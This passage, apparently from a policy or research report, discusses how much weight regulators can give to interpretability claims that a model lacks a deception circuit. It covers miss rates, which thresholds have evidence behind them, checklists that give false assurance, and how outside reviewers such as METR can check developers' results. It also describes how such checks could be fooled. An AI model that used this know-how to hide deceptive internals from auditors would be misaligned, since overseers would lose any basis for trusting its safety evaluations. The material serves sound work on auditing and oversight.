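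The same logic applies to the claim that a network has no circuit for deception. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has one, and that the search method gives a false positive 10% of the time. If the method misses 10% of such circuits, a negative result lowers the chance to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 3%

If the method misses half of them, the chance falls only to 12%. Without a miss rate from known-answer tests, a developer cannot tell which of these figures is closer to the truth, and tests on planted circuits may understate that rate. For now, a claim that a circuit is absent should probably not be the deciding factor in releasing a model.

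### Which thresholds have evidence behind them

Numbers in a standard can look more scientific than they are. Some follow from mathematics or have worked well in practice, but others come from habit or are first guesses.

| Threshold or rule | What supports it |
|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | Convention |
| 80% power | Convention |
| p < 5 × 10⁻⁸ in genome-wide studies | An estimate of the number of independent tests, and a good record of replication |
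| Average overlap above 0.8 for a stable circuit | Convention, which its authors offer tentatively |
| 80%, 90% or 95% of settings agreeing before a claim is filable | Convention |
| A score of at least 6 out of 10 for test awareness | Convention |
| No failures in 300 trials means a rate below about 1% | Mathematics, if the trials are independent and the developer notices every failure |
| A failure rate of 1% is acceptable | A judgement about harm, which no experiment can settle |
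| Measuring an effect on prompts not used to select it | Simulations and reanalyses of real brain scans |
| Replacing activations with values from other prompts, not zeros | Known-answer tests on small networks and four tasks in trained models |

Setting a threshold by convention is useful because it stops a team from choosing one that its result passes. But a regulator should not treat an overlap of 0.79 as a failure and 0.81 as a success when nobody has shown that circuits above 0.8 are correct more often. Researchers could test this by calculating the overlap for planted circuits and checking whether more stable results are also more accurate.

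### Checklists and false assurance

A common objection to standards is that a study can meet all of them and still be wrong. Lan and colleagues warn of "a false sense of rigor" when a study passes a checklist, and recommend that nobody rely on an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

Teams can satisfy most of the seven standards without meeting their purpose. They can choose a null that is easy to reject, write new prompt templates that barely differ from the old ones, or make the claim so vague that every setting supports it. Someone with no stake in the result can reduce this risk by choosing the null and writing the prompts.

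A more serious problem is that the seven standards may all miss the same flaws. If each independently rejected half of all false claims, only one in 128 would pass. But suppose one false claim in five has a flaw that none of the standards can detect, such as a wrong idea of what counts as deception. Then about 21% of false claims would pass, and adding an eighth standard of the same kind would hardly help.

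A regulator could run a known-answer test on the checklist itself by mixing real findings with plausible but false reports about randomly chosen attention heads, then counting how many of the false ones pass. If 4 out of 20 pass, the checklist's false-positive rate is roughly 20%, which is more informative than a vague sense of assurance. The test would not expose flaws that nobody has thought of.

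### Outsiders without access

The other common objection is that outsiders cannot replicate a finding about a model whose internals they cannot access. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic let METR send the model prompts and read its reasoning for ten business days, and supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. This was enough for a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research, but patching an attention head requires more than the ability to send prompts. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

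Developers can give outside reviewers different levels of access. When Anthropic published its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) with redactions, METR saw the full text and could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR refers readers to a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information. Developers who can share confidential documents under an agreement could arrange similar terms for experiments on activations.

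The outside team does not need a copy of the weights. It can write the prompts and analysis code, and the developer can run them on its own computers and return every result. The outside team then has to trust that the developer ran the code as written. As a check, it could ask the developer to run the same analysis on a few small networks, some with a planted mechanism, without telling the developer which ones have it. Wrong answers would reveal a faulty analysis, but a developer could still run the code honestly on the small networks and tamper with the results for the real model. To catch that, someone from outside would have to be present when the code runs.

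If a developer refuses even this, its claim about a circuit has had no independent check. The claim can still support a case that rests on other evidence, but a regulator has no good reason to treat it as decisive when judging a release.
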